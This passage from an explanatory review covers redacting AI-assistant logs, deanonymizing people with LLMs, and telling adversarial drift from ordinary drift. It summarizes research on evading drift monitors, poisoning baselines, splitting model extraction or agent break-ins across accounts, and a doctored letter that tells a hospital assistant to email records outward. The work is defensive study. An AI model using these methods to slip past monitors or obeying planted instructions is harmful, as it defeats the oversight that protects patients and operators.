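The 23.5% figure is not a good estimate for real logs. It comes to about 200 leaked credentials, and each of the 200 sessions leaked at least one. This suggests that each session contained one hard credential that the simpler methods missed, so the percentage mostly reflects how many easy ones the researchers included with it.

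SlotGuard's score of zero needs similar caution. Even if the planted credentials resembled real ones, a filter that missed one in 300 would have about a 6% chance of catching all 852. Xia and Park say that SlotGuard isn't guaranteed to find every sensitive value, and that they haven't yet tested it on real company data.

Its clearest advantage is that the agent can still complete tasks. The table shows the share of 200 test tasks that four models completed with each kind of redaction.

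| Model | No redaction | Generic labels | Typed placeholders | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

With generic labels, a model that needs to open a file gets only a word such as "PATH", which doesn't identify the file or its type. In a second test, which Xia and Park built from an existing benchmark of office tasks, generic labels reduced the success rate to zero for all four models, while SlotGuard's success rate was between 87.5% and 95%. These tests used artificial tasks that depend heavily on file paths, so generic labels may do less damage to a conversation about medicines. If the operator redacts only the stored copy, the labels don't affect the agent's work.

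Items without a fixed format, such as a file name that reveals a layoff, remain the hardest to find. SlotGuard's basic rules take about 14 microseconds per turn but often miss such names. An optional language model on the customer's computer looks for them and takes about three-quarters of a second. On a test set of sensitive file names, it raised the F1 score from 0.571 to 0.909.

The F1 score combines *recall* (R), the share of sensitive items that the detector finds, with *precision* (P), the share of its findings that really are sensitive:

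F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With an F1 of 0.909, recall could be as low as 0.909 / (2 − 0.909), or about 83%, though only if precision were perfect. At that recall, the detector would miss about one sensitive name in six.

### What 99% recall leaves behind

A redaction filter that catches nearly all secrets can still leave many in a large log. Suppose a company stores one million transcripts, and 20,000 of them contain a password or key. A filter with 99% recall finds 19,800 of those transcripts and misses 200. If a thief copies the log, a password or key from one of those 200 may be enough to break into the company's systems.

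The result is worse if a transcript contains several credentials, because the filter has to find them all. With three credentials in each transcript and 99% recall for each, the chance of finding all three is 0.99³, or about 97%. The table assumes that the filter's misses are independent.

| Recall per credential | Transcripts still exposed, one credential each | Transcripts still exposed, three credentials each |
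|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,000 | 5,420 |
| 99% | 200 | 594 |
| 99.9% | 20 | 60 |

A redaction filter's misses are unlikely to be independent. A company's programmers may all use the same unusual command, and a filter that fails on it once will fail every time. Recall for one team can therefore be far below the average on a test set.

The filter can also remove harmless text by mistake. If it wrongly alters 1% of the 980,000 transcripts without a credential, it damages 9,800 of them. For example, it may remove random-looking codes that identify a file or a software version because they resemble keys, and an investigator may need those codes. A stricter filter usually catches more real secrets but also damages more harmless text.

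If redaction misses a credential, the company can still replace it. If it changes its keys every month, a thief who steals an older log gets keys that no longer work. The hospital can't change Mrs Lind's medical history, so a diagnosis that redaction misses stays harmful for as long as she or her family would mind others knowing it.

### Identifying people without their names

A text can identify someone even after every name and address has been redacted. Suppose the hospital serves a city of 500,000 people. Perhaps one in 100 was born in 1951, one in 100 takes warfarin and one in 1,000 had an overdose in 2024. If these facts were unrelated, the expected number of people with all three would be 0.05. Someone who fits all three is therefore very likely to be the patient in the note, and her daughter or a neighbour may know enough to recognise her.

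Identifying someone from their text used to take a stranger a lot of time, because they had to read it, pick out the clues and look for a person who matched. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave this task to an AI agent with internet access. Using only pseudonymous profiles or conversations as starting points, the agent identified users of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and people whom Anthropic's interviewing software had questioned. The same work would take a dedicated human investigator hours.

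Lermen and colleagues also built attacks that compare two collections of text without searching the internet. A language model first extracts clues to each person's identity. The system then converts the clues into embeddings, as Clio does with its facets, and searches the other collection for the closest matches. Finally, a model compares the best candidates and rejects those that don't fit.

A thief could try the same with the hospital's log. Over a year, a nurse's chats might reveal that she works nights on a heart ward, recently moved from another city and is training for a marathon. A filter would leave most of these details in the log because they aren't names. If she mentions the same things on a public forum, the thief could match her posts to her chats and read everything else she asked the assistant.

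The researchers report high precision, meaning that the agent is usually right when it names someone, but precision doesn't measure how many people it fails to identify. Their subjects had also left traces elsewhere, and a patient who has never written anything online would be harder to find. Still, earlier attacks, such as the one on Netflix's film ratings, needed structured data, while this one works on ordinary text. An operator can no longer assume that a log is anonymous because nobody would bother to identify the people in it.

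The risk grows with the amount of text stored under one pseudonym. The hospital could reduce it by giving each chat a new random identifier, which would make it harder for a thief to link a year of one nurse's chats. But it would also make it harder for an abuse team to link the sessions of an attacker who splits a job across many of them.

Embeddings can reveal the text they were made from, even though a person can't read them. Operators often store them so that an agent can search a large collection of documents. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) showed that software can often reconstruct the original text. The method guesses a text, computes its embedding, compares that with the stolen one, corrects the guess, and repeats. It exactly recovered 92% of 32-token texts, which are about as long as the nurse's question. It also recovered patients' full names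 from embeddings of clinical notes.

The attacker must be able to run the same embedding model, and longer texts are harder to recover word for word. Still, a hospital that redacts its transcripts but keeps embeddings of the originals has kept much of the information it meant to remove. It should compute embeddings from the redacted text instead, or protect the existing embeddings as carefully as the original transcripts. Embeddings of redacted text could still help a thief match two collections, as in the attack by Lermen and colleagues.

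### What an investigator loses

Redaction usually hinders an investigator much less than having no text does. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) describes thieves using several organisations' AWS keys to run AI models. None of the organisations had turned on logging of prompts and replies, which AWS left off by default, so they couldn't see what the thieves had done. The security firm Permiso leaked one of its own keys with full logging switched on. Within minutes, someone was using it for a sexual role-play service, which made more than 75,000 successful requests in two days. Some of the conversations involved child sexual abuse. Permiso could have recognised the service just as well from text with names and addresses removed.

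In other cases, redaction removes the evidence investigators need. OpenAI discovered its agents' link to the break-in at Hugging Face when staff recognised Hugging Face credentials in stored files. A filter that replaced every credential with the same label would have hidden whose they were. The doctored letter in the hospital's files contains an instruction for the assistant to send records to an outside email address. A filter would remove that address as personal data, and the investigator would lose the best clue to who wrote the letter.

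Consistent substitutes can save some of these connections. If the hospital uses one secret key for its whole log, the same email address gets the same substitute in every session, and an investigator can see that two suspicious letters name the same recipient. But anyone who steals that key can calculate the substitute for every name on a staff list and search the log for it. SlotGuard avoids this by changing the key each session, but then an investigator can't use the substitutes to link sessions.

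The hospital could also keep a separate table that links each substitute to its original, and let only a few investigators open it. They could then recover the outside email address without reading the names of patients in other chats. The table would hold much less data to guard than a million full transcripts, but it would contain the items a thief wants most. If the hospital kept it on the same server as the log, one break-in would undo the redaction.

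## Why an attack can look like ordinary drift

Operators accept the risks of keeping a log partly because they expect to catch attackers by watching it. The hospital's log is harder to justify if staff can't tell a change caused by abuse of the assistant from one caused by a busy flu season. They can't identify the cause by comparing the log with a baseline, because that comparison measures only how much the data has changed.

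*Adversarial drift* is drift that someone causes on purpose to mislead a model or its monitor. It usually happens while ordinary data is changing too. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes attack detection as a worst case for methods that react only after a change. Attackers adopt new tools as soon as they appear and change tactics because security teams are tracking them, while legitimate traffic also keeps changing.

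### Changes in the inputs and in the right answer

Statisticians write X for an input and Y for the right answer. For the bank, X is a payment's amount, merchant type and other features, and Y is whether the payment is fraudulent. P(X) describes how often each kind of payment occurs. P(Y | X) is the probability of each answer for a given input, such as the chance that a 40-euro purchase in an electronics shop is fraudulent. The two together determine how often every combination occurs:

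P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

Either P(X) or P(Y | X) can drift. The December rise in spending changes P(X), but the classifier may still classify each payment correctly. When the thieves switch to small purchases, P(Y | X) changes, and the classifier starts to approve payments that it should hold.

The bank can measure P(X) immediately from its log, but to measure P(Y | X) it needs *labels*, the right answers for at least a sample of payments. Suppose the bank handles 100,000 payments a month, of which 30,000 are small, and 30 of the small ones are fraudulent. Thieves then move 570 of their purchases from the large group to the small one. The fraud rate among small purchases rises from 0.1% to about 2%, but the share of small purchases rises only from 30% to 30.6%. If honest customers happened to move 570 purchases the other way, the shares would not change, and no calculation based on purchase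 size alone could reveal what the thieves had done.

Labels usually come late. A customer may take weeks to notice a strange charge, and a bank that blocks a payment may never learn whether it was legitimate. Labeling malware is also laborious. According to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), an expert has to take the program apart by hand or run it in a closed environment and study what it does, and neither method scales to the number of new files.

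*Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) distinguishes local drift, which affects one region of the inputs (such as a single kind of attack), from global drift, which changes the relation between inputs and answers everywhere. Either can be abrupt, gradual or recurring. An attacker who can choose will prefer local, gradual drift, because most of the data then looks the same from week to week.

### Measuring a change

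Operators use a *two-sample test* to decide whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. Suppose a baseline sample of 1,000 payments contains 800 in shops and 200 online, and a current sample of 1,000 contains 700 and 300, so the online share has risen by ten percentage points. In a permutation test, software mixes all 2,000 payments, splits them at random into two groups of 1,000, and compares the groups' online shares, repeating this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of random splits whose difference is at least as large as the observed one. Random splits of these payments typically differ by about two points, so almost none would reach ten. The bank can therefore rule out chance, but the test can't show whether the rise came from an attack or from an ordinary cause such as Christmas shopping.

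For a quantity such as the amount paid, the bank could use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference between the two periods in the share of payments below any given amount. If 60% of payments were below 50 euros in January and 48% in March, and no other amount gives a larger difference, the statistic is 0.12.

A third measure, the *population stability index* (PSI), gives the size of a shift rather than the probability that chance produced it. Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, call it a standard measure of drift. The operator sorts the data into bins and adds up one term for each:

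PSI = Σ (current share − baseline share) × ln(current share / baseline share)

The bank's two bins are payments in shops, which fall from 80% to 70%, and payments online, which rise from 20% to 30%:

- Shops: (0.70 − 0.80) × ln(0.70 / 0.80) ≈ 0.013
- Online: (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30 / 0.20) ≈ 0.041

The PSI is their sum, about 0.054. It is the same whether customers are buying presents or a gang is testing stolen card numbers on websites. Operators customarily treat 0.25 as the alarm level, so neither event would trigger one.

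The PSI also depends on how wide the bins are. If the bank puts all payments between 50 and 100 euros in one bin, thieves can switch from 60-euro payments to 95-euro payments without changing the PSI. Narrower bins reveal more, but each contains fewer payments, so it varies more by chance.

### Fixed or renewed baselines

Suppose the online share rises by three points a week for ten weeks, from 20% to 50%. The bank can compare each week with the original 80/20 split or with the week before.

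| Week | Online share | PSI, fixed baseline | PSI, baseline renewed weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 32% | 0.076 | 0.004 |
| 7 | 41% | 0.215 | 0.004 |
| 8 | 44% | 0.275 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.416 | 0.004 |

With the fixed baseline, the PSI passes 0.25 in the eighth week. With the renewed baseline, it never exceeds 0.006, even though the bank's business has changed completely. Renewing the baseline every four weeks would help little, since the PSI would stay below 0.08.

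But the fixed baseline would raise the same alarm if customers had started shopping online, and it would repeat the alarm every week until someone replaced the baseline. The bank therefore has to choose between a fixed baseline that raises alarms about legitimate changes in customer behavior and a regularly updated one that incorporates the effects of slow attacks.

A more sensitive test doesn't remove the problem. If the bank compares 10,000 payments from each week, a two-sample test will easily detect a rise of three points, even against a baseline only one week old. It will also detect most honest changes of two points, such as those caused by a sale or a rainy weekend. (How many such alarms a security team can handle, and whether detectors can separate the two causes, come later.)

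Security tools involve the same choice between training once and continuing to learn. According to *From Noise to Signal* (2026), the statistical baselines in Wazuh and OpenSearch, two open-source log analysis tools, work well for sudden, short anomalies but may lose sensitivity when an anomaly persists, because it gradually becomes part of the baseline. *METANOIA* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about systems that look for intruders by recording how programs and files on a computer interact. Training such a system once leaves it open to drift, but simply letting it keep learning from new logs makes it worse at detecting intrusions.

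Slow change can also go unnoticed when the baseline is fixed. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, a single-author preprint, Hong (2026) gradually corrupted the sensor readings of four simulated robots. Software predicted each robot's next reading, and three kinds of detector checked for unusually large prediction errors. The first 300 of each run's 1,000 steps served as the baseline. Detection rates jumped from almost zero to almost 100% once the corruption grew faster than a certain rate. Below that rate, the detectors treated the errors as normal variation. The exact rate depended on the robot and the detector's settings.

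None of the detectors detected corruption that rose and fell in a regular wave instead of growing, at any strength Hong tried. The comparison with steady drift is uneven, because steady drift accumulates. At only 0.001 per step it reached 0.7 by the end of a run, while the strongest wave never exceeded 0.5. Hong didn't simulate an attacker, but the speed of some failures still matters for security. A one-legged robot often fell over within about 25 steps of the corruption starting, before any detector had enough data to respond. A bank could likewise lose money to a fast fraud while its monitor was still collecting a week of payments.

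### Drift that two windows cannot show

Hong's regular wave belongs to a larger class of changes that many detectors miss. Most drift detectors compare a baseline window of data with a current one. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) shows which changes leave every such pair of windows looking identical.

The proof makes assumptions that favour the detector. The detector has unlimited data, so random variation in the samples cannot affect its results. It raises an alarm whenever its measure of difference is above zero, and that measure is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It therefore never gives a false alarm, and if it misses a drift, the choice of windows must be the reason.

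Suppose the data at time t is a mixture of two distributions P and Q, with f(t) as the share of P:

D(t) = f(t) × P + (1 − f(t)) × Q

If f changes over time, the data drifts. The detector misses the drift if the average of f is the same in both windows of every pair it compares, however different P and Q are. The table applies this condition to the three usual kinds of baseline.

| Baseline | Drift the detector misses | Example from the bank |
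|---|---|---|
| The period just before the current window, of equal length | Any pattern that repeats once per window | A surge every Saturday, with seven-day windows |
| A fixed early period | A pattern that repeats once per current window and has the same average as the baseline | The same surge, if online payments had the same average share in the baseline |
| Everything since the start | Changes during the initial period, followed by a constant mix at that period's average | A mix that varied in the first month and then settled at its average |

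A thief can use these gaps only in a limited way. If fraud starts one Saturday, the current window contains fraud and the earlier one doesn't, so the ideal detector raises an alarm. But a thief whose payments were already in the baseline could concentrate a whole week's fraud into one hour every Saturday without changing the weekly average.

A slow, steady attack can succeed because real detectors need a threshold to filter out random variation, and the attack can stay below it. The proof doesn't account for this because its ideal detector responds to any difference, so it would detect a rise of three points a week, or even a hundredth of a point.

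Hinder and colleagues checked their predictions on artificial streams of 1,000 data points, with a current window of 100. They designed drifts for particular windows and ran each test 500 times. The results matched the theory with one exception. With a fixed baseline of 100 points, the test did not convincingly detect a repeating drift, and the smallest p-value in a run was usually between 0.28 and 0.63. With a baseline of 150 points, the p-value for the same drift was practically zero. An attacker would therefore need to know the operator's window lengths, and Hinder and colleagues add that such drifts may be numerically unstable.

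Operators can also use the gap deliberately. In data from a water network, a detector with one-day windows flagged weekends, when people use water differently. With one-week windows, it mostly flagged a leak, as the engineers wanted. The bank could likewise use one-week windows to stop its monitor from flagging the Saturday surge, but the monitor would then also miss fraud that follows the same weekly pattern.

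Testing each feature separately can also miss a change in how features combine. Suppose half of the bank's payments are large and half are made at night. In January the large payments are all made during the day, but in March they are all made at night. Both shares are still one half, so the tests find no change, even though large payments at night may be what the fraud team is worried about.

### What marks adversarial drift

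Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, identify three properties that might help an operator recognise drift caused by an attacker. Only the malicious inputs change. The change depends on the classifier in use, because the attacker learns how it behaves before trying to get past it. The change is also always aimed at making that classifier fail.

Research cited in *Trident* (2026) found that malware authors often upload early versions of their programs to public services such as VirusTotal, which scan files with many detectors. They use the results to modify the program until none of the detectors flags it. The final version is new to every detector partly because its author tested it against them.

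These properties are more useful for explaining adversarial drift than for recognising it. The bank can't tell that only malicious inputs have changed unless it already knows which ones are malicious, and it needs labels to see that the classifier is failing. Honest people also react to the classifier. If the bank often holds payments above 400 euros, a furniture shop may start splitting its bills, and its customers' payments will then look like those of thieves avoiding a limit.

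Sethi and Kantardzic simulated an attacker that also tries to avoid the drift monitor. They used four datasets, including phishing websites and mouse movements used to tell people from bots. The attacker first probed the classifier, mixing the probes with ordinary malicious inputs to avoid attention. It then built attacks from the probes that its own copy of the classifier labeled legitimate with the most confidence.

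One of the monitors worked without labels. It counted inputs near the classifier's decision boundary, where predictions are least certain, and raised an alarm when their number rose suddenly. It missed all four attacks because the attacker had discarded any input that looked uncertain. With no alarm to trigger retraining, the classifier averaged between 68% and 75% accuracy over the stream. A monitor that received the correct label for every input caught all four attacks, and retraining kept accuracy between 93% and 98%.

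Half of the inputs in the experiment were malicious, far more than a bank would see, which made the attack easier to detect because it affected more of the data. But the attacker could probe the classifier freely, whereas a thief who tests thousands of stolen cards may attract attention, and this made detection harder than it would be for the bank. Sethi and Kantardzic showed that an attacker can hide from a monitor, but they assumed that legitimate inputs never drift, so they didn't test whether a monitor can tell an attack from legitimate drift.

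Retraining can fail even after the operator discovers the attack. If attackers learn enough to copy legitimate inputs exactly, the classifier has no difference to learn from. The operator must then find new features to measure, and it can measure them in past attacks only if it recorded the necessary data.

### Evading the drift monitor

Acharya and Zhang studied the trade-off between fooling a classifier and staying unnoticed. They altered the measured features of malware so that a classifier would call it harmless, then used the PSI to compare the classifier's scores before and after. With very small changes, 3.1% of the malware passed as harmless and the PSI was only 0.0025. With much larger changes, 72% passed and the average PSI rose to 0.511, twice the usual alarm level. When they added a penalty for moving too far from the original features, 53% passed with an average PSI of 0.378.

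These figures seem good for the defender, since the successful attacks caused large shifts. The quiet attack may have achieved little. The classifier's accuracy was just over 95%, so it may already have been missing about 3% of the malware. The attacker also had full access to the classifier and changed lists of numbers rather than working programs, which makes the attack easier than a real one.

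However, Acharya and Zhang compared malware only with malware. An operator sees it mixed with harmless files and doesn't know which is which. Suppose 1% of all files are malware, the classifier originally gives every one of them a high score, and all harmless files get low scores. If 72% of the malware moves to the low group, the share of high scores falls from 1% to 0.28%. The PSI for all files is then:

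(0.9972 − 0.99) × ln(0.9972 / 0.99) + (0.0028 − 0.01) × ln(0.0028 / 0.01) ≈ 0.009

An attack that gets most malware past the classifier would therefore change the operator's index by less than 1/25 of the alarm level. The operator might still notice that high scores had become rarer, but might first conclude that less malware was circulating.

Some monitors judge each file separately instead of comparing whole populations. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested two of them, CADE and Transcendent, in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. CADE converts each file's features into a point in a smaller space and measures its distance from the centre of the known harmless files and the centre of the known malware. The further a file is from both centres, the more it has drifted. In most of the tests, a human analyst then examined the 500 most drifted files.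 To succeed, malware had to be classified as harmless and stay out of those 500.

The attacker knew only a tenth of the training files and had to work with substitute models built from them. Against the classifier alone, larger changes to the malware worked better, and on one dataset the success rate rose from about 78% to 100%. Against the classifier and CADE together, larger changes could reduce success, because they made the malware unlike the harmless files CADE was trained on. Transcendent was easier to fool with larger changes because it measures distance from the boundary between harmless files and malware, so an unusual file could still look clearly harmless.

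### Poisoning a baseline slowly

An attacker who can't hide a change may be able to get the detector to classify it as normal. If the operator retrains the detector on recent data, the attacker can *poison* that data by adding activity that makes a later attack look normal.

An early demonstration involved Abilene, a US research network. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) tested a detector of denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a target with traffic. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main patterns in which traffic on the network's links rises and falls together. It treated traffic as suspicious if four of these patterns couldn't explain it.

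*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) describes an attacker who controlled one location on a network and sent useless, highly variable traffic along the route they planned to attack the following week. The detector then learned to treat high variation on that route as normal. With clean training data, it missed 4% of attacks. Adding an average of 4% extra traffic to the route's links doubled that share, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. When the attacker instead increased the traffic by 5% a week for three weeks, the chance of evading detection reached 50%. The paper also develops a defence for this kind of detector.

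The faster a detector discounts old data, the fewer points such an attack needs. Suppose a detector accepts any point within a distance r of the average of past points, and the attacker wants to move that average by 5r. The attacker sends points at the edge of the accepted region. If each new point has a weight of 1/1,000, it moves the average by r/1,000, and the attacker needs 5,000 points. If the detector instead starts with 1,000 points and weights all points equally, each new point moves the average less than the last, and the attacker needs about 1,000 × (e^5 − 1), or roughly 147,000 points.

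These numbers assume that no legitimate points arrive in the meantime to pull the average back. The detector with the long memory also adapts much more slowly to legitimate change, so choosing between the detectors poses the same dilemma as choosing between fixed and renewed baselines. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) formally analyzes detectors with a limited memory, whereas earlier work had considered detectors that retain all past data.

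Slow poisoning doesn't always succeed. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested it on industrial control system detectors that kept learning while in use, and found them robust. The detectors were autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct data and treat whatever they reconstruct badly as abnormal. Poisoning them gradually is difficult partly because they read sensor signals in overlapping stretches of time, so the poisoned signal has to be much longer than the attack it prepares for.

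In 2026, Yang and colleagues found a related effect when they let an attacker add altered harmless files to the retraining data. An analyst correctly labelled them all as harmless, but each contained a pattern that the attacker later added to malware. With the smallest alterations on one dataset, adding the files raised the attacker's success rate against the classifier from about 78% to 86%. With the largest alterations, the pattern fooled the classifier almost every time even without the added files.

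Adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack on the drift monitors less successful. Both monitors could use an autoencoder, which must keep different files apart to reconstruct them. Too many poisoned files crowded the space around the centre of the harmless group, so the autoencoder moved files with the attacker's pattern further out, where they looked more suspicious. The effect was clearest in a small autoencoder, which had little room. The operator retrained only once, so the experiment doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by adding a few poisoned files every week.

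Operators who retrain without human labels take a greater risk. *ADAPT* (2025) proposes having a malware classifier learn from its own labels for new files, which avoids much of the cost of expert analysis. The paper acknowledges that an attacker could plant crafted files in the unlabelled data, and calls defence against targeted poisoning an open challenge.

### When the data is text

The experiments on banks, networks and malware use features that engineers chose in advance, but the hospital has to decide what to measure in its nurses' chats. It could count words, tool calls and refusals, or sort the chats by topic. New topics, model updates and attacks can all change each of these measures. The table gives invented examples.

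| What the hospital measures | An honest reason for a rise | An attack that could cause the same rise |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | A new rule tells nurses to paste in the full medication list | Someone buries instructions in long documents |
| Tool calls per chat | A new model version checks interactions more often | Doctored letters make the assistant fetch extra records |
| Questions about overdoses | The hospital opens a poisons unit | Someone uses stolen accounts to look for lethal doses |
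| Refused requests | The provider tightens its safety filters | Someone tests which wordings get through |

A model update is especially hard to separate from other causes. It changes the replies at once, and nurses then change their prompts in response. In a long chat, the model's earlier replies also become part of its next input. The hospital would probably record a new baseline after the update, and that baseline would include any attack already under way.

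A single doctored letter would not noticeably change most of these numbers, because it affects only one of that week's 14,000 chats. A campaign with hundreds of letters might cause visible drift, but by then the first letter could already have caused a leak of the ward's records.

Labels are also harder to define than in fraud detection, where a payment is either fraudulent or not. A question about ibuprofen may have several acceptable answers, and new medical guidance can make last year's answer to the same question wrong. To detect this kind of drift, the hospital would need a pharmacist to read a sample of replies regularly.

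With embeddings, nobody has to choose features, but the numbers depend on the model that computes them. If the hospital changes that model, every new embedding differs from the old ones, so the hospital has to recompute the baseline from the original text. If it has deleted the text, it has to start a new baseline.

For the simpler measurements, the hospital can compute a PSI from weekly counts, which it could keep for years without storing any text. But if prompts became longer in March, someone would have to read some of the March chats to find out why.

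## What helps to tell an attack from drift

Reading some of the March chats may explain why the hospital's prompts grew longer, but staff can often narrow the search first by checking which accounts sent the long prompts, whether a model update came out that week, and whether anyone sent many versions of the same question. They can't get this information from a PSI, but they can find some of it without the text of the chats.

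### Detectors designed to ignore planted data

Drift detectors often trigger a classifier's retraining, so an attacker who plants false data can make the classifier retrain on the wrong examples. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, tried to build a detector that reacts to genuine changes and ignores planted ones. It trains a small neural network to reconstruct recent data, and signals drift when the trend in the network's errors over one batch no longer helps to forecast the trend over the next. It limits the effect of planted data by reducing the influence of extreme examples during training and switching off inputs that resemble noise.

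The researchers tested their detector on 12 data streams, half of them artificial, with between one million and 9.6 million examples each. In one attack, they gave wrong labels to 5 to 25% of the examples. In the other, they inserted 10 to 100 groups of 250 invented examples, each group forming a coherent pattern. They ranked their detector against five earlier ones by how well each kept a classifier accurate, and it came first on all 12 streams under both attacks. The scores behind the ranks are hard to interpret because the paper defines them as a loss of accuracy but treats higher values as better.

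The detector can tell an attack from drift only if attacks look the way its designers expect. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that planted data makes up a small part of the stream and may come and go, while a genuine change becomes steadily more common. Thieves who slowly increase their small purchases would look like a genuine change, and a short rush of Christmas shopping might look like an attack. The tests also didn't include an attacker who knew how the detector worked.

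*Learn to Adapt* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2022) describes a system that, like CADE, measures how far each input is from the centre of each known class. It adds a second distance that compares whole groups of inputs, because an altered input can be close to a genuine one while its group has an unusual shape. The paper uses network traffic with seven kinds of attack and a set of web addresses that includes domains used by advanced hacking groups.

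To imitate drift, they removed some classes from the training data and checked whether the detector flagged them as new. With two classes removed from the network data, the detector's F1 score was 0.942, against 0.897 for CADE. With four removed, the scores fell to 0.813 and 0.704. They then injected adversarial examples and described their detector as stable when these made up 20% of the test data in each class, while the accuracy of the other detectors fell steeply. But the detector would flag a new class of traffic whether it came from an intruder or from software that the hospital had just installed.

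According to *What Changed?* (2026), detectors that track a classifier's errors attribute every alarm to a change in P(Y | X), even if only the inputs have changed, while detectors that compare inputs can report only a change in P(X). To distinguish the two kinds of change, the paper proposes a monitor that computes a separate statistic for each. In theory, the statistic for P(Y | X) is exactly zero when only the inputs have changed. At the bank, the December rise in spending would affect the statistic for P(X), and the thieves' switch to small purchases would affect the one for P(Y | X).

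The bank could use this to decide whether to retrain, but not to determine whether it had been attacked. New medical guidance changes the right answers without an attacker, and a flood of junk requests changes only the inputs. The monitor also needs labels.

### Runs of similar queries

An attacker who can't see inside an image classifier may send it thousands of slightly different versions of one picture until it makes a mistake. Because these pictures look suspicious only as a series, *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed keeping a history of queries. The system stored a list of numbers for each picture and measured how close a new picture was to the most similar earlier ones.

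*Blacklight* (2020) pointed out that these comparisons were slow and that the system cleared its history after each query it caught, so an attacker with several accounts could carry on. Blacklight instead computes hashes of small pieces of each picture and keeps them in one store for all accounts. It flags a new picture that shares too many hashes with an earlier one. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that, in early tests, defences of this kind reduced the success rate of some attacks to as low as 0%.

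Blacklight doesn't need a long history. Its developers suggested emptying the store once a day, and estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to finish even the fastest successful attack. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) repeats this estimate but describes another way past the defence, in which attackers test how much they must change each picture for the defence to treat it as new. The operator can respond by flagging pictures that are less alike, but will then flag more honest users.

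A security camera sends many nearly identical pictures, so similarity alone doesn't indicate an attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) therefore adds a second check, which looks for a pattern over time in the classifier's scores. An attacker chooses each picture based on the last result, so the scores tend to move in one direction. The scores for camera stills should vary without such a trend, although a camera filming a sunset might produce one.

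On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the two checks together found nearly all the attack queries, with a reported false-positive rate of 0.06. Blacklight's rate was 0.42, mostly because of the camera stills. After the researchers tuned Blacklight for accuracy, it raised no false alarms but found only 54% of the attack queries. The paper defines the false-positive rate in two conflicting ways, as the share of harmless queries that the system flags and as the share of flagged queries that are harmless, so an operator can't use these rates to predict its workload.

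### Groups of accounts that act together

A company that wants to copy a chat model can spread thousands of different maths problems over many accounts instead of sending nearly identical queries. In the single-author preprint *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) asks whether a provider could notice this if it had only the queries to go on, for example because the attacker had disguised the payment and network data.

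The monitor converts every query into an embedding and summarises each account by the topics of its queries. It then looks for a group of accounts that depart from recent traffic together, and compares that group with the most unusual groups from past weeks. In real WildChat traffic with 50 planted accounts, each about as active as an ordinary account, it detected straightforward copying in 86 to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that examined each account separately detected almost none of it.

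The monitor detects coordination, which can be innocent. When Khilar simulated customers who were testing the model on a standard set of maths questions from three or ten accounts, the alarm went off in 79 to 80% of weeks, about as often as for copying. Better software can't solve this if honest groups sometimes behave exactly like the copiers. Suppose such an honest group appears in a share π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in at most a share α of weeks. The alarm can then go off in at most α/π of the weeks with an honest group. Since the copiers' queries look the same, the chance of catching them has the same limit:

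highest possible detection rate = α / π

If honest groups appear in 20% of weeks and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of all weeks, it can catch the copiers in at most 5% of weeks.

If the copiers differ only slightly from honest users, the provider can still detect them by watching for longer. On average, the best possible test takes about ln(1/α) / D weeks, where α is the accepted probability of a false alarm and D measures how much a campaign changes the distribution of the monitor's weekly scores. If α is 1%, the test takes about five weeks when D is 1 and 46 weeks when D is 0.1. The provider needs only the weekly scores for this test, so it can delete the queries.

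Copiers can also mix ordinary prompts into each account's traffic. This cut detection by the first version of the monitor from 85% to between 21 and 24%. A revised version, which compares only the direction in which each account departs from normal and ignores the distance, still caught 50 to 96% of such campaigns in fresh data. Campaigns that got past every detector improved a small student model at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did.

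Planted accounts were easier to detect in these tests than they would be at a large provider, because they made up 14 to 50% of the monitored accounts. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught them reliably without too many false alarms.

Agents can similarly split up a break-in. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) divided hacking tasks into pieces that looked like ordinary engineering and gave them to agents on separate accounts. A monitor that read one session at a time caught these attacks only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

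Their own monitor gives each session a suspicion score and groups similar sessions from different accounts. Once a group has accumulated enough suspicion, a language model reads its most suspicious sessions together. In simulated traffic, this monitor caught the attacks about 30% earlier than the ordinary monitor, though the advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused wording across several accounts. Unlike Khilar's monitor, it has to keep some text so that the language model can read earlier sessions.

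### Where the changed data came from

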